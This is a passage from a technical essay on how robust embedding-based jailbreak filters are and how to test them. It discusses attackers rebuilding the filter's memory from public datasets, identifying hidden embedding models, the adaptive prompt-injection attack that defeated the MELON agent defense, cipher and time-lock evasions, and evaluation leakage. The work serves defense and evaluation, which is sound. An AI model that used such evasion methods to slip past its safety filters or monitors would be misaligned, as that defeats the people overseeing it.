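Computing power is different, because the provider can't control what attackers run on their own machines. Athalye's team argue that a defense doesn't become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr's team give their attackers a large computing budget, and don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. GuardrailAgent's code is public, so attackers can practice on a private copy. At 0.6 cents and 6.8 seconds per prompt, 10,000 trials of the input check would cost about $60 and take 19 hours, or less time if the attacker ran several at once.

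### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. An army in the field could easily lose its equipment or codebooks. If the cipher's security depended only on a short key, the army could change the key and carry on.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. A developer may still keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. For example, the secret can be random numbers drawn afresh for every input. A single random vector added to every network output would not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

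It is also practical to assume a fully informed attacker, because a filter that withstands one also withstands a less informed attacker with the same resources. Passing a test against the less informed attacker doesn't show that the filter would withstand the fully informed one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that full access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defense.

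The parts of a memory filter make poor secrets by these standards. A developer can change the threshold in seconds, but only within the narrow range that keeps false positives acceptable. Changing the embedding model means re-embedding the whole memory and choosing a new threshold. The memory is the hardest to replace. It is useful because it holds the attacks that people use, so a developer can't swap them for different ones after a leak.

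### Could the memory stay secret anyway?

Even if leaks are rare, an attacker can aim at GuardrailAgent's memory without seeing it, because anyone can find the public datasets behind it (JailbreakBench, DoAnythingNow and ToxicChat). The system's software searched dataset titles on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, ranked the results by likes and downloads, and copied out the prompts. An attacker could run much the same search or download the three datasets, which the paper names.

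The copy would not be perfect. Popularity rankings change, and a filter in use also collects attacks from its own traffic. Under the basic rule, these unknown entries can only help the defender:

highest similarity to the public entries ≤ highest similarity to all entries

If the attacker's copy gives a prompt a score of 0.72, the prompt scores 0.72 or higher in the real filter. With a threshold of 0.8, it passes unless a private entry raises its score to the threshold. Private entries therefore have some value, which a tester can measure by running the same attack with and without them.

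This calculation assumes that the attacker has the right embedding model. A developer could keep its name secret too, but Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, identified hidden embedding models through queries alone. They tested document search systems with 53 different embedding models. The attacker had access to 19 of these and had to name the model in use or recognize that it was not one of the 19. The attacker succeeded every time when the system showed its full ranking of documents, in 94.3% of attempts when it showed three unordered results, and in 92.5% when it showed only an answer that a language model had written from them. A memory filter usually returns much less, often just a refusal, so these rates may not apply to memory filters.

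An attacker who can't identify the model could use a public one as a stand-in, but evidence is mixed on how well this works. *SentAttack* (2026) proves that two models give similar scores if their embeddings of every text are close. If the embeddings have length 1 and never differ by more than δ, the cosine similarities differ by at most 2δ. With a δ of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, a prompt that scores below 0.7 on the stand-in is sure to pass the real filter.

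Real models rarely meet this condition directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that two models' embeddings of the same text often had a cosine similarity near zero. But the researchers could train a translator to convert one model's embeddings into another's, with similarities to the correct embedding as high as 0.96, which suggests that different models arrange texts in much the same way. They normally trained the translator on a million embeddings from each model, though, and an outsider sees none of the filter's embeddings unless the filter's database leaks.

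Direct experiments give mixed results on whether attacks transfer between embedding models. The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tunes documents on one search model so that others will also retrieve them. Across five other models, these documents reached the top ten results 64.7% of the time on average. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports weaker transfer, and Garra and colleagues' method for systems that show only answers depends on queries that work on one model and fail on others. These attacks also try to make a text more similar to a target, whereas someone evading a memory filter has to make it less similar to every stored attack, which may be easier or harder to transfer. A developer who relies on keeping the embedding model hidden should therefore test with both a stand-in and the real model, and report both results.

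### What secrecy was worth to MELON

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested the secret of a defense called MELON in this way. MELON protects AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a calendar, from prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's request.

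*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that runs the agent a second time on the same retrieved material, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the second run produces a tool call, such as sending money to a stranger, the call probably came from the retrieved material. MELON embeds the tool calls from both runs and raises an alarm if any pair has a cosine similarity above a threshold. Combined with a defense that adds text to the prompt, it held the attack success rate to 0.32% with GPT-4o.

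The secret in MELON is the neutral task. Nasr's team attacked MELON with a search program in which a language model repeatedly modifies the planted text. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time even though the program was given no explicit information about the defense. By chance, it found texts that triggered the harmful tool call only in the run with the user's real request. When the team gave the program full details of MELON, it soon began adding a condition that told the agent's model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarizing a file, and the success rate rose to 95%.

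Secrecy prevented about a fifth of the attacks that a fully informed attacker could have carried out (19 of every 95). This is a real benefit, but far too small to justify the original near-zero figure, even allowing for the different models and setups. The condition would probably still work if the developer only reworded the summary task, so the developer would need a different kind of task. MELON has no memory of past attacks, so these percentages don't predict how much secrecy would help a memory filter. They do show that an attacker with a good enough search can defeat a mechanism without knowing what it is.

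### The case for unskilled attackers

Some researchers think that tests against fully informed attackers exaggerate the danger. The best-known statement of this view is Apruzzese and colleagues' slogan, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't freely query software that detects network intruders or see its gradients, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

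The argument is partly valid for jailbreaks, since a filter that stops copied prompts prevents real misuse. Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed every detector they tested, still consider detectors useful against "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks".

But this view supports only the claims about repeats and variants. Even for those claims, the developer needs evidence about the service's actual attackers, such as a sample of traffic that reviewers have checked for attacks the filter missed. The view can't support the claim about someone who designs attacks against the filter, because it depends on such people being rare. The comparison with network intrusion is also imperfect, because anyone can query a public chatbot, and attackers can search for wordings without computing gradients. Once one capable person publishes a working attack, unskilled users can copy it until the filter's memory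 includes it.

### A threat model for an example filter

The later sections use the example of a hypothetical company that runs a public chatbot behind a memory filter. The threat model for this example is as follows.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Matching rule | Block a prompt if its highest cosine similarity to a stored attack is above the threshold |
| Threshold | 0.80; the attacker knows it |
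| Embedding model | A public model that reads the whole prompt; the attacker has a copy |
| Memory | 2,000 attacks from 20 families: 1,600 from public datasets and 400 from the company's own records |
| Knowledge of the memory | All 2,000 entries in the main test; only the 1,600 public ones in a second test |
| Other defenses | The chatbot's own training to refuse; no check on its answers |
| Attacker's goal | A working attack for each of 100 harmful requests |
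| Allowed input | One message of up to 2,000 tokens, with any wording |
| Refusals | The same text from the filter and the chatbot, but the filter responds faster, so the attacker can tell them apart |
| Queries and accounts | 1,000 queries to the live service per harmful request, from up to ten accounts |
| Computing | No limit on the attacker's own machines; the testers report what they used |
| Updates | None during the main test; in normal service, staff add confirmed attacks once a day |

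The main test follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so the attacker knows the company's 400 private attacks. The second test withholds them but is otherwise identical, so the difference between the two results measures how much keeping them secret helps the filter.

The company makes three claims, all at a threshold of 0.80 and with a false positive rate of at most 1% on 10,000 harmless prompts from ordinary traffic:

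- **Repeats:** the filter blocks all 2,000 stored attacks.
- **Variants:** the filter blocks at least 95% of new prompts from each of the 20 stored families.
- **Adaptive attacks:** an attacker with the knowledge and resources in the table obtains working attacks for at most 5 of the 100 harmful requests.

A tester who finds working attacks for six of the requests within these limits has refuted the last claim, even if the filter passes every test of the other two.

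## Why a finite memory leaves gaps

An attacker who faces the company's filter needs a prompt that the chatbot will answer and that the filter doesn't recognize. Take one harmful request, and let W be the set of all prompts that would obtain the requested help if they reached the chatbot. A bypass exists if, for some prompt x in W,

the largest of cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ)) is at most τ

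The developer needs every prompt in W to lie close to some stored attack, so a single prompt that doesn't is enough for the attacker. The condition concerns only whether such a prompt exists. A tester has to search for one to learn how hard it is to find.

In the toy example from the first section, suppose someone invents an attack with embedding (0, 0, 1). Its similarities to the three stored attacks are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, so it passes the filter at a threshold of 0.8. The developer could store the new attack, which would block it and its close neighbors. Lowering the threshold to just under 0.6 would also block it, but would block the harmless travel guide too, which scores 0.67. Or the developer could switch to an embedding model that places the new attack nearer the old ones, although this would also change the embeddings of all other prompts.

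### How many examples would cover everything

Geometry shows how far the first remedy can go. Cosine similarity depends only on angles, so every embedding can be treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so each stored attack blocks a round cap that extends 37 degrees from its own point. On an ordinary globe, each cap covers a tenth of the surface. Covering the whole globe takes more than ten caps, because round caps have to overlap to leave no gaps.

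Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the same cap takes up a much smaller share of a sphere with many dimensions. In d dimensions, the share is at most half of 0.6 to the power d − 1, where 0.6 is the sine of the angle. This gives a minimum for the size of the memory:

number of examples ≥ 2 / 0.6^(d−1)

Each added dimension multiplies the minimum by about 1.67. A lower threshold makes the caps wider and the minimum smaller.

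| Dimensions | Minimum at threshold 0.8 | At 0.7 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 42 | 15 |
| 20 | 33,000 | 1,200 | 140 |
| 50 | 150 billion | 29 million | 112,000 |

*Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) proves a similar bound by comparing areas. Its formula is slightly different and, at a threshold of 0.8, gives a minimum of about 170 examples for 10 dimensions and 17 billion for 50. The paper also gives an upper limit on the number needed, so a finite memory could in principle cover the whole sphere, but for 50 dimensions that limit has 40 digits. The company's 2,000 stored attacks could not cover a sphere with 15 or more dimensions, and in 50 dimensions they would cover at most one part in 74 million.

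This is an idealization, because most points on the sphere correspond to no text, and most texts are not jailbreaks. The number of stored examples needed depends on how many independent directions working attacks can vary in, and how far they can vary. Suppose every prompt in an attack family has a similarity of at least 0.95 to some central point. Any two of these prompts then have a similarity above 0.8, so a single stored example blocks the whole family, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the attacks instead spread evenly up to 60 degrees from the center in 50 dimensions, covering them would still take roughly 100 million examples.

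### What each remedy costs

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that follows the basic rule. Its memory holds 13,811 English attack prompts, and each embedding has 1,024 numbers. The experiments varied the size of the memory, the threshold and the embedding model, so they measured the trade-offs of all three remedies.

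At a fixed threshold, adding an example to the memory can only enlarge the set of blocked prompts, including harmless ones. When Alanova's team increased the memory from a quarter of its examples to all of them, detection of English attacks rose from 95% to 98%, while the false positive rate rose from 63% to 80%. On prompts machine-translated into Russian, detection rose from 65% to 82% and false positives from 23% to 44%. No live service could use a threshold this loose, but both rates would still move in the same direction at a stricter one.

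The company limits false positives to 1% of harmless prompts. If no harmless prompt matched more than one of the 2,000 entries, each entry could match only five harmless prompts in a million on average. Doubling the number of entries would halve that figure. In practice, entries overlap, so each can match more harmless prompts within the same limit, but an entry that overlaps with others also adds less coverage.

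Lowering the threshold has the same kind of drawback. The table shows results from Alanova's team on English prompts from four public collections. For the first three, the lower threshold is the one that best balanced the two kinds of error.

| Collection | Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that supplied the memory | 0.79 | 27% | 1.3% |
| | 0.725 | 78% | 28% |
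| JailbreakBench | 0.79 | 20% | 1% |
| | 0.714 | 41% | 17% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.78 | 5% | 1% |
| | 0.619 | 50% | 29% |
| Safe-guard prompt injection | 0.60 | 99% | 0.4% |

The last collection consists mainly of attacks with familiar templates, and the filter had almost no tradeoff to make there. JailbreakBench and Aegis are hard tests for a store of past attacks because they contain many harmful prompts that follow no jailbreak template. The poor result on the first collection is more worrying because its test prompts came from the same source as the memory.

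GuardrailAgent's false positive rate of 1.6% is for the whole system, which combines memory with other checks. On the same 1,000 harmless prompts, Chang and colleagues measured 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 (a guard model from Meta), 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard 4 also caught fewer jailbreaks, 72% against GuardrailAgent's 94% when the target model was ChatGLM3-6B. OpenAI's service did worse than GuardrailAgent on both measures, blocking the most harmless prompts and catching only 40% of the jailbreaks.

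Some users may have much more than the average 1.6% of their harmless prompts blocked. The Rome itinerary and the debugging exercise were both role-play requests, and only about 100 of the 1,000 harmless prompts were role-plays. If all 16 blocked prompts came from that group, GuardrailAgent blocked about 16% of harmless role-play. A higher threshold might let these requests through, along with more of the attacks that use a role. Deleting mislabeled entries, such as the one that matched the Rome request, should reduce detection little or not at all, so a developer should do that before changing the threshold.

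A better embedding could in theory improve both rates by moving attacks closer together and harmless prompts farther away. Alanova's team compared three embedding models at a false positive rate of about 1%, and none was best in every test. On the English prompts with familiar templates, multilingual-e5-large caught 95% of attacks and BGE-M3 caught 92%. On machine-translated Chinese prompts from the first collection, multilingual-e5-large caught 5% and BGE-M3 caught 22%. None of the three caught more than 8% of the Aegis attacks in any language.

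An embedding that sorts ordinary inputs well may also be easier to attack. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, labeled handwritten digits by a vote of the 75 nearest stored examples. They measured the average change an attacker had to make to a digit to alter its label.

| What the system compared | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Average change needed |
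|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Features from a standard network | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Features from a network trained to group each digit tightly | 99.4% | 1.71 |
| Features from an adversarially trained network | 97.3% | 3.04 |

The network that grouped the digits best could be fooled with the smallest change. Adversarial training recovered most of the lost robustness but reduced accuracy somewhat. The results are for small pictures, and the attack may not have found the smallest possible changes. Even so, these results are a reason not to choose an embedding model only by how well it separates ordinary test prompts.

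### When nearest-neighbor rules are robust

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels an input by the stored examples closest to it. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018), the classifier stores n examples, each with one of two labels, and takes a majority vote of the k nearest. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may move an input a limited distance. The paper defines an input's robustness radius as the distance to the nearest point that gets a different label.

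The first result concerns a fixed k, such as 1 or 5. Suppose the examples are spread continuously through the space, and in some region both labels occur, with probabilities that change smoothly from place to place. As the number of stored examples grows, the robustness radius in that region shrinks to zero, because with enough examples there will be a spot very close to any input where the k nearest examples all have one label, and another where they all have the opposite label. The attacker only has to move the input to the right spot. In such a region, a larger memory therefore makes the attack easier, even though the classifier may be fairly accurate on ordinary inputs.

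The second result is more favorable. If k grows at least as fast as √(d · n · log n), where d is the number of dimensions, the classifier becomes as robust as the best possible one that knows the true probability of each label. But with 2,000 examples and 768 dimensions, this expression is about 3,400 before any constant factor, which is more than the number of examples in memory. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also consider such a large k impractical.

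They therefore proposed keeping k at 1 and pruning the store so that examples with opposite labels are always more than a distance r apart. They proved that, with enough data, this classifier has a robustness radius close to r wherever examples are dense and one label clearly dominates. In experiments, it beat ordinary nearest neighbors on one dataset with two dimensions and another with seven. It also beat a version that added adversarial examples to the store, which is close to what the maintainer of a memory filter does. In a test on pictures of digits, with 784 dimensions and 2,000 stored examples, pruning slightly lowered accuracy against small changes to the image and helped only against larger ones. A typical memory filter has about as many dimensions and examples as this digit test.

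These theorems don't apply directly to the basic rule, which stores only attacks and uses a threshold. MAAG is a closer match because it also stores harmless prompts, but it compares averages instead of taking a vote. The theorems also measure the attacker's effort as distance in the space where the examples lie, but changing one word of a jailbreak may move its embedding a little or a lot.

The basic rule has a similar guarantee with the same weakness. In the toy example, the reworded developer-mode attack has a similarity of 0.93 to its stored original, an angle of 21 degrees. To escape that entry's cap, the attacker has to move the embedding at least 16 degrees farther. Nobody can say in general how many words the attacker must change to do this, or whether the attack would still work afterwards.

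Separation still matters for text. Where harmful and harmless prompts lie close together, as they seem to in role-play, a small rewording can change the decision, and storing more examples won't separate them. Attacks on nearest-neighbor classifiers also become more effective as the data vary in more independent directions, according to work by Amsaleg and colleagues cited by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri.

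### The tradeoff in stateful defenses

A stateful defense stores incoming queries and checks whether any are suspiciously similar. Designers built the first ones for image classifiers, because an attacker who can't see inside the classifier usually sends many slight variations of one picture. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how many of these queries such a defense can detect at a given false positive rate.

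The defense turns each picture x into features H(x) and raises an alarm if the features of two queries lie within a distance τ. The analysis assumes that distances between features roughly follow distances between pictures:

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The attacker adds random noise δ to an ordinary picture. Write M for the average distance between two ordinary pictures. To avoid flagging unrelated pictures, the developer has to keep τ below K_U · M / (1 − false positive rate). An attack query can set off the alarm only if the size of its noise is at most τ / K_L. Together these give

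detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − false positive rate)

The bound is loose in practice. K_U is at least as large as K_L, so the limit on the noise is never smaller than the average distance between two unrelated pictures. Attackers normally add much less noise than that, and the bound then allows a detection rate close to 100%. The bound also hardly changes between a false positive rate of 1% and one of 10%.

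The experiments are better evidence for the tradeoff. Hooda and colleagues tested two defenses, Blacklight and PIHA, on large samples of ordinary pictures, up to a million in most settings. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary ones. Stronger noise made the tradeoff worse for the defender, but it also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of how to change the picture.

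The reasoning behind the formula applies to text, but the formula itself doesn't, because prompts have no standard distance equivalent to ‖x₁ − x₂‖ and changing one word can reverse the meaning. The more closely harmless prompts resemble the stored attacks, the higher a developer must set the threshold to avoid blocking them, and the less an attacker has to reword an attack to avoid a match. But heavier rewording may weaken the jailbreak.

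### Impossibility results for filters

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail whatever their design. The strongest such result is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle and writes the puzzle into an innocent-looking prompt. A language model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell that the prompt contains an instruction.

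The theorem covers memory filters, because looking up an embedding takes far less computation than writing an answer. A jailbreak written in cipher exploits a similar difference if the chatbot can decode it and the embedding model can't. Storing encoded attacks helps against ciphers that people have already used, but an attacker can choose another.

The result shows only that no fast filter works for some language models. Ball's team constructed the model in the proof for this purpose and acknowledges that its behavior may be contrived. They argue, however, that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and they cite the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but in these the model cooperates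 with the attacker through a secret or public key. None of the theorems shows that a bypass exists for a particular chatbot and memory, or how long an attacker would need to find one.

Experimental support for a general limit is weaker. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) increased the number of queries that several filters could use to choose safe answers from a range of models. The share of harmful answers fell and then leveled off above zero. But most of the filters relied on keywords and simple rules, and the researchers also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. The leveling off may be due to these crude methods, so it is weak evidence of a limit on better filters.

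### Could a small memory be enough?

The best argument for memory filters is that the coverage calculation counts attacks that nobody can write. If nearly all working attacks belong to a few templates, or if the embedding captures what a prompt asks for but not its wording, a few thousand examples could cover those attacks. Neither the geometry nor the impossibility results rule this out for a real chatbot.

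Some evidence supports the first possibility. Chang's team found that prompts from AutoDAN, an automatic attack program, looked different but kept giving the model the same instruction, to play a role in "Developer Mode". After the memory gained only a few examples, detection of AutoDAN prompts came close to 100%. In tests by Alanova's team, a memory of English prompts caught 78% to 92% of attacks with familiar templates at about 1% false positives, even after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. With one example of each of six attack strategies, Peng and colleagues' two best methods cut the success of new attacks of the same kinds more than fifteenfold. However, one of those methods fine-tuned a guard model and the other wrote text-matching rules, so neither was a memory filter.

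All of these attacks came from people or programs that had no reason to avoid resembling the remembered attacks. When a template works, attackers reuse it, so past attacks would cluster even if thousands of other templates worked equally well. Peng's team warn that attackers who know about a rapid-response system may design new strategies to evade it, and they leave this to further research.

The evidence that an embedding can capture intent is weaker. Jaiswal and colleagues list detecting paraphrased and restructured attacks as one advantage of embedding search. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a detector whose score stays low through a prompt's role-play template, then rises when it reaches the harmful part. The paper presents this as a response to meaning and illustrates it with four harmful and two harmless prompts.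 But the detector uses an embedding table that records which tokens appear, so it may be reacting to harmful words. Its formal guarantee covers small changes to the embeddings but not changes in wording.

A developer could test whether working attacks cluster by paying several independent groups to find ones as far from the memory as possible. After each round, the developer would add the new attacks to the memory and record what share of the next round fell outside its coverage. If that share dropped close to zero while the groups could still easily jailbreak the unfiltered chatbot, a small memory would probably be enough. If the share stayed level, attackers would still have many directions left to explore. Measuring how much the attacks already in the memory vary would be cheaper, but would cover only what attackers have tried so far.

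To test whether an embedding captures intent, the company could put its 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar subjects into the same 20 disguise templates, making 2,000 prompts of each kind. If the embedding captures intent, a harmful prompt should lie closer to harmful prompts in other templates than to harmless prompts in its own template. If prompts group by template instead, the filter mostly detects disguises, and an attacker can get past it with a new one.

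## Testing on attacks the memory has not seen

To find out how a memory filter handles new attacks, a tester can delete a whole attack family from its memory, send the filter prompts from that family and count how many it blocks. The test takes little effort, so it makes sense to run it before any adaptive attack. If the example company's filter misses most of the deleted family, an attacker with a copy of the memory only needs to choose a family that isn't in it.

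The company's 2,000 stored attacks come from 20 families, or about 100 per family. The tester removes one family from the memory, runs that family's prompts through the filter at the usual threshold of 0.80, then restores the family and moves on to the next. Under the basic rule, deleting entries can't make the filter block more harmless prompts, so the threshold can stay at 0.80. The tester should publish all 20 detection rates, not only their average.

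The tester has to judge which attacks belong to the same family. For example, PAIR and its close relative TAP both use a language model to keep rewriting a prompt until it works. Removing only the PAIR prompts from the memory would make the test too easy, so the tester should remove both.

### How near-copies get into a test

A simpler method is to set aside a random tenth of the collection for testing, but this test can be little harder for the filter than a replay of the stored attacks. The company would have 200 test prompts, each with about 90 relatives from the same family still in the memory. If the family uses a fixed template, those relatives may differ from the test prompt only in the harmful request.

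*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) measured how much the choice of split matters for a small prompt-injection classifier. The 5,441 prompts were synthetic and covered 16 categories. On a random tenth held out from the training collection, the classifier labeled every prompt correctly, but about 70% of these test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. A second test included three types of attack missing from the training data (encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages). Accuracy fell to 75.5%, while labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66%.

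Most of this drop seems to come from the missing attack types, not the new wording. The second test also used new wordings for the familiar types, and the classifier still caught all of those attacks, but it caught only 18% of the encoded ones. Removing near-duplicates from a test is therefore not enough if the same attack types remain on both sides of the split.

When Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on a test of those two types and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But on prompts in formats that the dataset did not contain, the classifier now caught 96% of harmful encoded prompts and also flagged 91% of harmless encoded ones, up from 8%. The training data had no encoded harmless prompts, so the classifier had learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack. A held-out test needs harmless prompts in the same formats as the attacks,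 or a classifier that flags nearly everything encoded will appear to succeed.

Near-copies also make a test look larger than it is. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attack prompts that all contain essentially the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests before using it. If a filter misses 5% of a family's prompts, a sample of 59 independent prompts has only about a 5% chance of containing no misses, so a perfect score on that sample would be fair evidence for the company's claim to block 95% of variants. The same score on 59 copies of one prompt with different endings would be much weaker evidence.

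*Gate AI* (2026) checks for this kind of leakage by grouping prompts that come from the same parent prompt or share most of their text, and keeping each group on one side of the split. It also tests the filter on an ordinary random split, and the gap between the two scores estimates how much the near-copies helped. It uses one threshold for all 16 test collections. Choosing a new threshold for each collection would mean tuning the filter on the test prompts.

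Sometimes the training and test data share a source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers by holding out each of its 17 datasets in turn. It reports that 11 of them contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could score well on a random split by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. It also merges two datasets with different names because both came from games built on identical instructions to protect a password. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work that found standard splits raised a common accuracy measure by several points compared with holding out whole datasets.

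GuardrailAgent's main test overlaps with its memory in this way. Part of the memory comes from JailbreakBench, which includes prompts made by PAIR and GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The test set comes mostly from another benchmark, but it also contains GCG and PAIR prompts. Two role-play templates in the test, AIM and DevMode, come from the same research project that supplied another part of the memory. The second check also overlaps with the test, because its 30 summaries cover the papers that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. The detection rate of 93% to 94% that Chang and colleagues report is therefore mostly evidence of how well GuardrailAgent detects new prompts from known attack families.

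Some detectors do pass a held-out test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model. The researchers trained it four times, each time leaving out one of four attack families, and it caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family with no false positives. All four families pursue the same goal, so a detector trained on three may recognize the fourth more easily than it would recognize an unfamiliar type of jailbreak, since jailbreaks have many different goals and disguises.

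### Splitting by date

Developers have to build a filter from past attacks and use it against later ones. A tester can imitate this by filling the memory with attacks known before a chosen date and testing on those that appeared afterwards. Most public collections lack the necessary dates, so Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled a dated collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025).

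A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining with correct labels, apparently because the attacks changed slowly.

The decline is much milder than the one Akhi found, partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, Piet's team drew ten templates at random and attached a different harmful request to each. On average, half the draws favored templates with the most votes, and the rest favored those gaining votes fastest. A popular template can therefore keep appearing for months, so many later test prompts are old attacks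 with new requests.

This is a reasonable way to estimate how a filter ages when most attackers copy popular jailbreaks. But the dataset leaves out jailbreaks made by optimization programs, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. A tester who splits by date should also report the detection rate separately for jailbreak families that first appeared after the cutoff, because the overall rate may mostly reflect familiar templates.

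### MAAG's results by family

The abstract of the MAAG paper reports 98% detection accuracy, but results vary widely between attack families. Leng's team tested 850 prompts from each of six methods: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DrAttack (which breaks a request into harmless-looking pieces), Base64 encoding, and translation into Zulu. The team also turned off parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of attacks caught.

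| Attack | Full system, range over five models | Memory matching alone | Language-model check alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 94–99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| GCG | 96–99% | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| PAIR | 76–98% | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack | 65–98% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Zulu | 19–92% | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Base64 | 60–100% | 0% | 88% | 60% |

The last three columns show one model, apparently Llama2-7B, since the combined results match that model's. The full system caught an average of 70% of attacks on Llama2-7B and 93% on Mistral-7B across the six families.

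The results for memory matching alone matter most here because they come closest to testing a memory filter without help. Matching caught nearly all of the repetitive AutoDAN prompts, about half of the DrAttack prompts and almost none of those in Base64 or Zulu. It missed every Base64 prompt because each was closer to MAAG's average of similar harmless prompts than to its average of similar attacks. Leng and colleagues don't specify which attack families were in the memory when each test began. The memory may have held no Base64 attacks, or it may have held some, but the hidden states of encoded prompts didn't resemble each other enough to help with matching. A held-out test would have distinguished between these explanations.

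Adding the memory to the language-model check improved detection of GCG and PAIR but worsened it for DrAttack and Base64, two of the six attack families. One plausible reason is that the reviewing model receives the memory's label, and a wrong "harmless" label may lead it to let an attack through. The results for DrAttack and Base64 conflict with the conclusion by Leng's team that both parts are indispensable.

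The paper also reports about 85% accuracy on "never-before-seen" jailbreaks from a collection called WildBench. It doesn't explain how the team made sure the memory contained no similar attacks. If this is the WildJailbreak collection in the paper's list of datasets, which has 2,100 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 91%. Accuracy is a poor measure when one kind of prompt is much more common than the other.

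### How quickly a memory learns a new family

If a filter misses a new family of attacks, the developer will want to know how many examples it needs before it starts to catch the rest. As a rough guide, GuardrailAgent's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. Chang's team averaged this learning curve over three runs on a mixture of more than 1,400 prompts, with an empty memory at the start and all outside sources turned off.

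The mixture seems to consist of nine attack methods applied to 160 harmful requests each. If the order was random, the first 90 prompts contained about ten from each method, so the curve shows how well the system recognizes methods it has already processed several times. It is not evidence that 90 examples of some attacks protect against others.

Chang's team also ran the nine methods separately. Detection of AIM, DevMode and GPTFuzz (a program that makes small changes to jailbreaks) was close to 100% after only a few stored examples, as it was for AutoDAN. Detection of PAIR and TAP improved much less, because their rewritten prompts vary much more in meaning.

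GuardrailAgent's summaries of research papers didn't solve this problem. Comparing a prompt with the summaries was enough to detect most attack methods, but comparing it with individual stored prompts worked better for PAIR and TAP. The memory therefore mattered most for PAIR and TAP, which were also the families it learned most slowly.

A detector that learns by retraining shows similar differences. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, which caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. After they disguised the same prompts, it caught 50% with a role-play template, 20% with computer code and 12% with Base64. They then built a small detector that flags unusual prompts and retrains on them one at a time. For each of ten attack types, they kept 50 prompts for testing and used the rest for updates. The detector reached its best detection rate after a median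 of two updates, but Base64 and Zulu took longer, and the slowest type needed 38.

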